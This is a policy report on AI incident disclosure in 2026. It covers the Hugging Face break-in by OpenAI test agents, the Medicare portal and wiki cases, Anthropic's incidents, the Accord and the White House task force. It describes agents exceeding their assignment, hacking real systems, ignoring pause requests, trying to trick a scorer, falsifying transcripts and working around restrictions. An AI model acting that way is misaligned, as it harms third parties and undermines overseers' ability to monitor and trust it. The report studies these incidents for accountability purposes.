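Gold Eagle depends on the 2015 sharing law. A senior White House official said the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law expire, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Even with the law in force, companies should not assume its protections apply, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). It was unclear whether a platform run by a university counted as an official channel for sharing with the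 government. Shane Barney, a former federal security official, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that companies had seen little detail about their protections and might withhold information, especially about flaws that had no fix yet.

### No duty to report incidents

*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, says that Gold Eagle is for reporting vulnerabilities and that companies should keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. Developers had no federal channel for reporting attacks by their own models. The June order does not require operators or developers to report incidents. Its section on prosecution covers people who use AI to break into computer systems, including those who use AI agents, but does not mention developers whose agents break in without instructions.

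The testing framework also has no process for companies to publicly report incidents that their models cause before release, sources told Axios. The text is secret, so it could contain a confidential process, but no published account mentions one. Congress had not passed a law on reporting such incidents, and state laws did not cover an event like the Hugging Face attack. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators.

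Suppose the stray model in the furniture retailer's case got in through an unknown flaw in common online-shop software. The model's developer could report the flaw to Gold Eagle, and thousands of shops might get a fix within weeks. But the order would not require the developer to disclose that its model had already used the flaw, or to tell the retailer.

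## AI agents that broke into real systems, and how late this was disclosed

In July 2026, the month the White House launched Gold Eagle, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside researchers all published accounts of the break-in, so it is unusually well documented for an unauthorized agent attack.

### The test the agents were taking

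OpenAI was measuring how well several models could hack, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent has to exploit a known weakness in a program and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI ran the models with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

The benchmark included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the attack. Some tasks were impossible because the weakness didn't let anyone in, which the benchmark's developers hadn't noticed. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked hopeless, and some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

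OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. On the evening of 8 July, one agent stuck on an impossible task left a request for help where other agents could find it, and they answered. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

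The agent that started the board passed its notes to another agent with a larger computing budget, which then gave out hundreds of assignments. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes the result as a sprawling hierarchy. Agents duplicated each other's work and ignored requests to pause.

Most of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026), attributes roughly 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

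### What the agents reached

On 10 July, agents obtained credentials for several Hugging Face user accounts. Early on Saturday 11 July, they first took data from the company's servers, and by the afternoon they could run their own commands there. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours quickly joined in.

Over the weekend they ran code on dozens of servers and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the company's internal messaging system. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder had opened a limited set of internal datasets. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Changes to a popular model could have affected everyone who downloaded it.

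The damage extended beyond Hugging Face's own systems. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol copied some private test data from the platform into a public dataset. Others took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and launched later attacks from it. In a July update to its first statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

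Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July. The agents then attacked OpenAI's own network, and by 19 July they had administrator control of one of its research clusters. OpenAI said the attack did not affect its customers' data.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, was that the models had broken into Hugging Face to cheat on the test by getting the answers. It described them as "hyperfocused on finding a solution".

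METR reached a different conclusion after two of its staff and Greenblatt, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of what one agent did and the reasoning it wrote down. Within hours of the first message, agents on the board had worked out how the test generates its flags, so they could produce the right answer to any task. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected an automated scorer to also check their transcripts and fail them if they hadn't used the intended weakness. They thought Hugging Face might hold records of other ExploitGym runs that would show them how the scorer worked and how to trick it.

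OpenAI's version of the test had no second check, so an agent could have passed by submitting its flag. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face brought "no improvement on evaluation score".

In August, OpenAI still called the search for solutions a primary driver, but it also described the agents' preoccupation with the scorer. METR's explanation fits the evidence better because it accounts for agents that kept attacking for days after they had the answer. It is also more worrying for a potential victim, because agents trying to understand a check that doesn't exist could go on searching indefinitely instead of leaving once they have the answer.

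Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their assignment. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another decided not to run code on Hugging Face's system and paused until a different agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline. METR found that agents mostly joined because they expected the results to help the group.

The agents also experimented with falsifying their own transcripts. METR found false entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7%. These were all small tests, apparently meant to prepare for fooling the scorer, and the agents rarely seemed interested in deceiving people. The investigators could not rule out having missed subtler changes. A reporting system that depends on developers' records therefore needs a way to check those records.

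OpenAI chose the period that METR's investigation covered, and they agreed to leave out OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in and the company's response. The investigators had too much material to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they call "often-unreliable". METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models and estimates that it used about $400,000 of credit.

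OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. METR says the company removed nothing important to its conclusions except what the report points out. It also says it knew that a report could discourage other developers from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings. Still, an investigator that depends on a company's cooperation has a reason to soften its criticism, and so would a government agency that relies on voluntary reports.

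### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its monitoring software, which uses AI to sort real warnings from routine ones, flagged it, and its staff then had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions. They tried leading commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. They then used GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own machines, and finished in hours an analysis that they say would usually take days.

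The company told law enforcement and published its account on 16 July. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model they ran on or who was responsible for them.

OpenAI learned of the attack later, after a security alert on 19 July flagged unusual activity on its own systems. On 20 July its staff connected that activity to Hugging Face, and the next day OpenAI notified Hugging Face and made its own role public. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack a "significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

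In that first statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. But people familiar with the investigation said in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI had been alerted. Both accounts can be true. OpenAI did detect the activity itself, but six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out and three days after Hugging Face had disclosed the incident publicly.

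OpenAI had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents knocked out an internal software service. Security staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase an earlier message board, and testing resumed. The leaders handling the outage did not know about the board or understand what it meant. A duty to report incidents would not have helped at that point, because the people responsible for reporting did not know they had an incident to report.

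OpenAI has since called the attack a "warning shot". It locked away the research model, delayed some training and promised tighter isolation and more monitoring. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, asked for more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that his requests included $100 million worth of computing power for building cyber defenses, and that OpenAI release the details so others in the industry could study them. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November.

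### Three cases that outsiders brought to light

After July, researchers began looking for other traces of OpenAI's agents, and they found some.

The first was on a little-used German wiki, where agents had been leaving each other messages since 24 May. When a moderator noticed in June and started deleting the pages, the agents posted backups. According to SiliconANGLE, visitors from OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the site the way people do on 21 June, and the agents' edits stopped the next day. This timing strongly suggests that somebody at OpenAI had found out. The company did not discuss the matter publicly until Reuters reported it around the start of September. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) described weeks of silence.

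OpenAI said it had classed the wiki episode as "misalignment", meaning that a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, and that it had always treated misalignment as a research subject to write up in technical publications. It followed the usual routine for security incidents with the Hugging Face attack because that attack had harmed another company's security, according to the statement in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. OpenAI conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*.

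Leaving notes on a wiki is much less serious than stealing a company's credentials, and many people wouldn't call it a break-in. But the moderator had to clean up after the agents however OpenAI classified the event. If developers can classify an event as research, they can also choose not to disclose it.

The second case involved RubyGems, a public repository of packages for the programming language Ruby. The Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, found malicious activity there and traced it to OpenAI's agents. Two people familiar with the matter said OpenAI's employees realized their AI was responsible only after the group had found the activity, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026).

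The same report describes the third case. In September, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in the German city of Bielefeld, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts by 13 May. The agents had used the accounts to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses, but nobody found evidence that they got in.

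OpenAI replied that its August report had already disclosed the May event. That report mentioned that agents had stolen one user's credential to open a biology-related file. The researchers said the probing went beyond what OpenAI had described. OpenAI notified Hugging Face about the probing after Wiedermann-Moeller raised it, which suggests the researchers were right.

Wiedermann-Moeller believes OpenAI could have prevented the July attack if it had caught this behavior in May. That is possible but hard to show, since neither he nor OpenAI found a direct link between the two episodes. Hugging Face would at least have learned from a report in May that someone's agents were testing its defenses.

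### The Australian Medicare portal

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were taking a hacking test. In June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website while doing ordinary research.

OpenAI's researchers had asked an AI agent to look into public spending on medicines. The agent tried one technique after another to get the data, got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, and opened both public and non-public files, according to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page dates the intrusion to 18 June and adds that the agent wrote files to an internal server.

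The hacked portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, holds statistics, and officials found no sign that the agent had seen anyone's personal information. Headlines about the hack made it sound worse than it was. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems might also have been compromised and that Australia's signals intelligence agency was still investigating.

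OpenAI said it learned of the breach in August, while reviewing its models' past behavior. On 10 September it emailed a general government mailbox. The message reached the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September, Australian time. He called the episode "unacceptable" and criticized the delay and the choice of a general mailbox. He also ordered an urgent review and asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offense.

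### Cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic examined them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

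The models had been told that everything was simulated, which is a better excuse than OpenAI's agents had, but Anthropic did not accept it. It concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done. UK government testers reported another incident that is not among the four.

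On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described actions Claude had taken on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude ran into a restriction and worked around it. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The disclosure helped prompt the task force's warning to AI companies the following week.

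In one case that involved no break-in, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police system marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little harm. But the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", The Business Times and Fortune reported in October.

Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

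### How long disclosure took

The delays below are counted from the day of the event, or from its first day if it lasted more than one. "Notice" means the day the developer told the victim or a government.

| Event | Date | Notice | Made public | Delay in days | Who found it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents probe Hugging Face | 13 May | September | Credential theft on 26 August; probing by 17 September | To notice: about 120. To publication: 105 for the theft, up to 127 for the probing | An independent researcher found the probing |
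| OpenAI agents use a German wiki | 24 May | No known date | By 7 September | To publication: up to 106 | A wiki moderator; OpenAI staff apparently knew by 21 June |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 24 September | To notice: 84. To publication: 98 | OpenAI, in August |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | 16 July by Hugging Face; 21 July by OpenAI | To notice: 10. To publication: 5, or 10 for OpenAI's role | Hugging Face |
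| Claude sends police a false tip | July | About two months later | 9 October | To notice: about 60. To publication: 70 to 100 | Anthropic |

Reuters wrote that after the Hugging Face attack, AI companies disclosed other cases "often weeks or months after they occurred". Every event in the table except the July attack took at least 70 days to become public, so "months" is more accurate than "weeks". The sample is small, and late disclosures attract more press coverage than prompt ones. The test incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google aren't evidence either way, because the break-ins are harder to date than the announcements.

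Reuters also wrote that some cases came out only after independent researchers had discovered them. That is true of two OpenAI cases, the probing in May and RubyGems. It is largely true of a third, the wiki, although OpenAI seems to have known about that one long before. OpenAI found the Medicare breach itself, and Anthropic found its October cases through its own review.

The delays had different causes. In the Medicare case, OpenAI didn't know about the breach for at least six weeks, and possibly ten. After it found out in August, it took between 10 and 40 days to send the email. The Australian government then took five days to pass the message from the mailbox to its cyber specialists. In the wiki case, people at OpenAI apparently knew within a month, but the company said nothing in public for up to 78 days after that.

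A promise of leniency could shorten delays like the one in disclosing the wiki episode, if OpenAI kept quiet for fear of legal trouble. OpenAI said it hadn't thought of the episode as a security matter, and a clear definition of what to report would better address that problem. Neither measure would have helped during the weeks when OpenAI didn't know its agent had been inside the Medicare portal. To detect such cases sooner, developers have to watch their agents more closely. The five-day delay in the mailbox is the easiest problem to fix, since a government only has to publish an address that somebody reads.

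A reporting deadline has the same weakness if it runs from when a company becomes aware of an incident, as CIRCIA's 72-hour deadline would. A developer that rarely checks its logs could meet such a deadline and still report an incident three months after it happened.

### A criminal who used an AI agent

Nobody ordered the attacks described so far, but criminals also use agents. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), published a year before the Hugging Face attack, describes a criminal who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers, emergency services and government bodies. The agent scouted for targets, collected passwords and got into networks. It also helped choose which files to take, studied the victims' finances to decide how much to demand, and wrote the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded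 $500,000.

Anthropic banned the accounts, built a tool to detect similar activity and gave technical details to the authorities. It had less reason to keep quiet than OpenAI had about the Medicare portal, because a criminal had abused Anthropic's product and the company could say it had caught him.

The victim of such an attack may not be able to tell it from an unauthorized one. When Hugging Face published its account on 16 July, it was considering whether the attacker had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safety rules or had used a freely available model that had none. Both explanations assume a person was behind the attack. Nobody had told Hugging Face that the agents belonged to OpenAI and were in the middle of a test.

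## Trump's change of position and the creation of the task force, September and October 2026

In mid-September 2026, after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. Fifteen days later he had six technology companies sign a safety agreement at the White House, and on 4 October he announced the task force that would later discuss incident reporting. Over those three weeks his language changed much more than his policy on regulation, which stayed almost the same.

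### The "hoax" posts of 14 September

On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He cited AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI and an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over "the entire internet" and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI (also called SpaceXAI in press reports) agreed over the weekend, and Altman wrote that competitive pressure should not "justify recklessness".

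Trump answered on 14 September with six posts on Truth Social. In one he wrote that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", according to the Associated Press report *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (ABC News, 2026). In another he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and ridiculed the idea of robots "marching into our Cities", according to the AFP report *'I am the hoax buster'* (RTL Today, 2026). He compared the fears to global warming and the Russia investigations of his first term, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

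His main target was Amodei, whom he accused of posing as a "perfect little angel". The administration was already on bad terms with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had tried to label a security risk. Trump also asked why the leaders of an industry would want regulation that would bankrupt them, and called opponents of AI and data centers "Treasonists, Traitors, and Leakers". *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump blamed Democrats for stoking the panic. The same day, he called Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and assured the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

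The posts were mostly about extinction and robot takeovers. In the passages quoted by the two news agencies, Trump did not deny that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He also took credit for having stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, which suggests that he saw some real danger. A person can consider a robot uprising a fantasy and still want to know when an agent breaks into a bank. But "all other things bad" is a broad phrase, and Trump was answering an essay that cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down.

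He may have overstated what the executives wanted. The Associated Press reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk were calling for more government oversight. But in the post the AP quotes, Altman asked the government for help with "international coordination", and AFP describes Amodei's essay as a call for AI companies to slow down.

Most of Trump's earlier actions in 2026 were consistent with the posts. In May he postponed the executive order on AI and security, and the version he signed in June left the testing of new models voluntary. Basu calls him an "accelerationist from the start", meaning someone who wants AI development to go faster. AI offered Trump a race that the United States was winning, new data centers and power plants, a booming stock market, and technology executives competing for his attention. However, the September posts were more dismissive of AI-assisted hacking than the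 June order, which treated it as a threat to hospitals, banks and utilities.

### From the posts to a task force

By 23 September Trump had called for an AI czar and an "AI Force". Cilluffo and Sellers (2026) noted in *The president has called for AI leadership. Here’s the mission* that the details were unclear. Both work at Auburn University's McCrary Institute, which studies cyber threats to critical infrastructure. They wanted a requirement to report serious incidents quickly to the government and affected organizations, and to preserve the evidence. They also warned that a new title or organization would achieve little without clear goals and powers.

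The Accord followed on 29 September. At about that time, Trump abruptly ended a session after a reporter challenged him over his "hoax" remarks, according to *Trump Handlers Cut Event* (Wilkins, 2026). By mid-October the new task force had warned developers about late disclosure and agreed to commission a study that would cover the control of AI models, a subject Trump had been ridiculing a month earlier.

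### Possible reasons for the change

Trump doesn't seem to have explained the change himself, so any explanation has to rest on the timing and the documents.

The evidence is strongest for the break-ins. The Accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways, and four of its six signatories had disclosed such cases. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the Accord as Washington's response to "the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet".

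The Hugging Face attack had been public for almost two months when Trump wrote his posts, so it cannot explain the change by itself. New cases kept coming out. Google disclosed its Gemini break-ins the same week as the posts, and Australia's prime minister announced the Medicare breach on 24 September. That announcement came too late to have prompted the call for an AI Force, but it may have added to the pressure for the Accord.

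The calls for a slowdown clearly provoked the posts, which came two days after Amodei's essay. Whether they also led to the task force is less certain, because Trump at first rejected them. They may have influenced him indirectly, through the markets and other governments. AFP reported that the alarm was sending share prices down, and an agreement signed by the executives who had frightened investors could help to calm the markets. The UN's human rights chief called for urgent action, and the Security Council planned a meeting on AI for the following week, when Trump also expected China's president at the White House.

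Trump may also have been thinking of the midterm elections on 3 November. Opposition to data centers had become a major campaign issue, and his posts defended both data centers and AI. David Sacks, his AI adviser, and Sacks's podcast co-hosts suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop", or psychological manipulation campaign, tied partly to election season. But that belief could just as well have hardened Trump's position, and the link between the elections and the Accord is an inference from the dates.

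His advisers' influence is hard to trace because they disagreed. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pressed for action on AI since the spring. Sacks spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", and Huang, who had influence with Trump but did not work for him, thought people exaggerated the risks. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed person, reported that Altman met Trump on the sidelines of a Republican convention in Dallas the week before the posts. If Altman argued for caution there, Trump still wrote the posts on Monday.

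### A new official name for AI

On 29 September Trump signed two documents. One was an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in federal usage. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that agencies must use the new term in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order applies only as far as the law allows.

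Trump had proposed the name at the UN General Assembly the week before, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and "super" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes.

For now, the order defines SI using federal law's existing definition of AI, which broadly covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set, including a bank's fraud filter. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. AI developers, however, typically use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

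The double meaning could lead to attacks going unreported. If a federal notice asked the Ohio bank to report "SI-powered attacks", its security staff might think this meant something far more exotic than the agent they suspected of copying their customer files, and report nothing. Giella reported on 6 December that some agencies still wrote "AI", although Trump had called anyone who avoided the new name "the enemy".

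Two days earlier, Trump had defended "super" as the more accurate word. He added that "sometimes it might be too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that". The remark was offhand, but in September he had ridiculed people for urging caution.

### The Accord

The other document was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Six executives signed it with Trump: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Altman was speaking at OpenAI's developer conference that day, and Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for the company. Microsoft, which had published its own code of conduct on the day of the "hoax" posts, did not sign.

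The text is one page long, with a second page for signatures. It asks companies that train and deploy the most advanced models to set up four layers of controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes each layer. The right-hand column below applies them to the furniture retailer whose server a test model broke into.

| Layer | What the Accord asks for | How it might work in the retailer's case |
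|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and use; ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Monitoring software notices the model leaving the test network and stops it |
| Internal checks | A team confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work, and that somebody fixes the problems | The team discovers that nobody read the logs for three weeks |
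| External audit | An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work | Outside specialists look for other open connections |
| Board oversight | An independent committee of directors receives reports from the staff and the auditors, and ensures that somebody fixes the problems | Directors learn of the break-in and ask what has changed since |

As Mascellino describes them, none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the retailer or the government about the break-in. Reports go to the company's own directors. The external auditor might also learn of the break-in, but its job is to judge the controls. A developer could therefore do everything in the table and still disclose the incident months later or not at all.

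The controls could still prevent some break-ins and help developers notice others sooner. OpenAI took at least six weeks to discover that its agent had entered the Medicare portal, and a team that regularly tested the company's monitoring might have found the gap. The board committee could also help by giving internal safety warnings another way to be heard, if the directors were willing to listen. According to Basu, The New York Times reported during Altman's speech on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed such warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

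Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to "a constitution", but it has no legal force. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into "laws or regulations". The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that mislead customers with promises they don't keep, as it has done over privacy policies. It is doubtful whether a general pledge made at the White House would count as such a promise.

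Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump. The two biggest model developers also had commercial reasons to look responsible. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could pass $2 trillion, and in its leaked prospectus it warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, and Altman had put off OpenAI's public share sale until the company could "make confident safety decisions".

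### No new regulation

Trump had barely changed his position on regulation. He told reporters that AI companies should police themselves and praised their "tremendous self-policing". He had promised not to "stifle" the technology that same morning, when he presented an AI-powered website for federal services. Vice President JD Vance also said that day that the administration preferred to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles reported. On 14 September Trump had argued that constraints would let China overtake the United States. The Accord did not conflict with that argument, because it let the companies develop new models as fast as they liked.

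In mid-September Trump took warnings about AI models that act without instructions as an attack on himself and the industry. By the end of the month he had signed a text that treats unintended hacking as something companies should prevent, and in October he assigned officials to work out what the government should do. He still expected the companies to act voluntarily.

### The task force's leaders and members

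Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force in a post on Sunday 4 October. He wrote that it would "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence" and protect Americans' interests, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). In the same post, he told it to coordinate the government's dealings with critical infrastructure organizations, AI companies and civil society groups, according to Geller's *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (2026).

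Jay Clayton, who coordinates the country's intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence, leads the task force with the chairman of the FTC (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He had dealt with late disclosure before, as chairman of the SEC from 2017 to 2020. In September 2017 he announced that intruders had broken into the SEC's filing system and might have traded on what they found. SEC staff had detected the break-in in 2016. Five months after the announcement, the SEC issued guidance that pressed public companies to disclose important cyber incidents promptly.

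The FTC has authority over AI developers but not over banks, which have their own regulators. A developer that confides in the task force is therefore confiding in a body whose co-leader could investigate that developer. This may encourage developers to take the task force seriously, but it could also make them careful about what they volunteer.

Ruberry also names the vice president, the defense secretary, Treasury Secretary Bessent and Sacks as members. Emil Michael of the Defense Department is a vice chair. Several of these people already worked on related programs. The Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and the Defense Department includes the NSA, which has the central role in the voluntary testing of models.

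The members started with different views of the problem. Bessent wanted faster action, while Sacks had suggested, only a few weeks before joining the task force, that somebody had manufactured the alarm about the AI risks it would examine.

### The charter, the risk report and the deadline

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on Thursday 15 October. It also agreed to commission a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The council is to evaluate the risks of AI in cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure, in biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses), and in "model control and accountability".

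Attacks on operators belong mainly to the first area, and models that escape their developers' control belong mainly to the third. An agent that escapes from a test and breaks into a power company would come under both. The council will therefore have to decide whether to treat such a case as a security failure at the power company, a control failure at the developer, or both, and that decision affects who should report it.

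The council has ties to the people who asked for its advice. Trump's January 2025 order re-establishing it gave its two top positions to his science adviser and his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, then Kratsios and Sacks.

The task force must also write its own report, within 120 days, on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the federal government's responsibility. The deadline would be 1 February 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement on 4 October, and 12 February if it began with the charter on 15 October. The later date has better support, because Gold, who had seen an announcement of the task force's first decisions, writes that adopting the charter started the period. Ruberry's article, written on the day of Trump's announcement, mentions the 120 days but gives no starting point.

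Either date falls after a new Congress convenes in January and about two months after the 2015 sharing law's extension was due to expire. The White House was already reviewing the CIRCIA rule in October. The task force could not wait for its final report if it wanted to influence those decisions, which may help explain why its members discussed incident reporting as early as November.

### CISA's absence

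CISA had no visible part in the new task force, as Geller pointed out the day after the announcement and again on 2 November. Experts warned in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) that without the agency the group could struggle to work with operators on AI security. Geller says CISA was left out of public discussions about the task force, so its staff may have contributed in private.

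It is not clear why the White House gave CISA no public role. Officials may have thought the agency could contribute little after its staff losses. They may also have wanted a small group of senior people who could settle disagreements between departments, which an acting director of a shrinking agency would struggle to do.

CISA is difficult to replace for incident reporting because existing and planned rules direct many operators' reports to it. It also controls its own incident form and could have added a question about AI to help officials start counting how many reported attacks were AI-powered. Security staff at a power company are far more likely to have a contact at CISA than at the office of the director of national intelligence.

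## The October warning to AI companies and the question of who is liable

Late on Friday 9 October 2026, five days after Trump announced the task force, its leaders publicly warned AI developers that they must disclose incidents involving their models "immediately" and remedy all the harm. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes the leaders as saying they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility".

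The warning followed Anthropic's disclosure of Claude's unintended actions on real websites, including the false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Stan, a test model had also submitted visa applications. Stan's article dates the warning to the following week, but *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) was already quoting it on 10 October.

### A demand with no stated legal basis

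Eastland describes the threatened consequences as "unspecified". In the published passages, the task force's leaders cite no statute and name no office that should receive the reports. They also don't define what counts as an incident, although OpenAI had stayed silent about the wiki episode partly because it classed it as research.

Eastland writes that the task force told developers they were required to report, but no federal law contained such a general requirement. A task force cannot create one by announcing it; Congress would have to pass a statute, or an agency would have to issue a rule under a statute it already enforces. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its 15 October meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites.

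Developers still had reasons to take the warning seriously. The government had put two Anthropic models under export controls in June, and one of the four officials behind the warning, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). But Anthropic had come forward voluntarily, and a public rebuke followed within hours. That might discourage other companies from disclosing embarrassing incidents they find in their own logs.

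### The case for relying on lawsuits

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, argued that existing liability law would make AI safer than new rules would. Bessent told Congress in September that safety was best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". He also opposed the "liability exemption" he said AI companies were asking for, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

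A sensible argument for this position is that companies that must pay for the damage they cause have a reason to prevent it, and they know their own models better than officials writing rules for them do. Rules for AI agents could also be out of date before they took effect, as the slow progress of CIRCIA suggests.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, agrees that companies should pay for the damage. But Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, objects to using liability as an argument against regulation, as he thinks Sacks did when promoting an interview with the investor Joe Lonsdale. Marcus calls liability "pointless" without suitable regulation, which goes too far, because courts have long decided whether companies were careless even when no detailed rule applied. Rules do help victims, though, since breaking a safety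 rule is often good evidence of carelessness.

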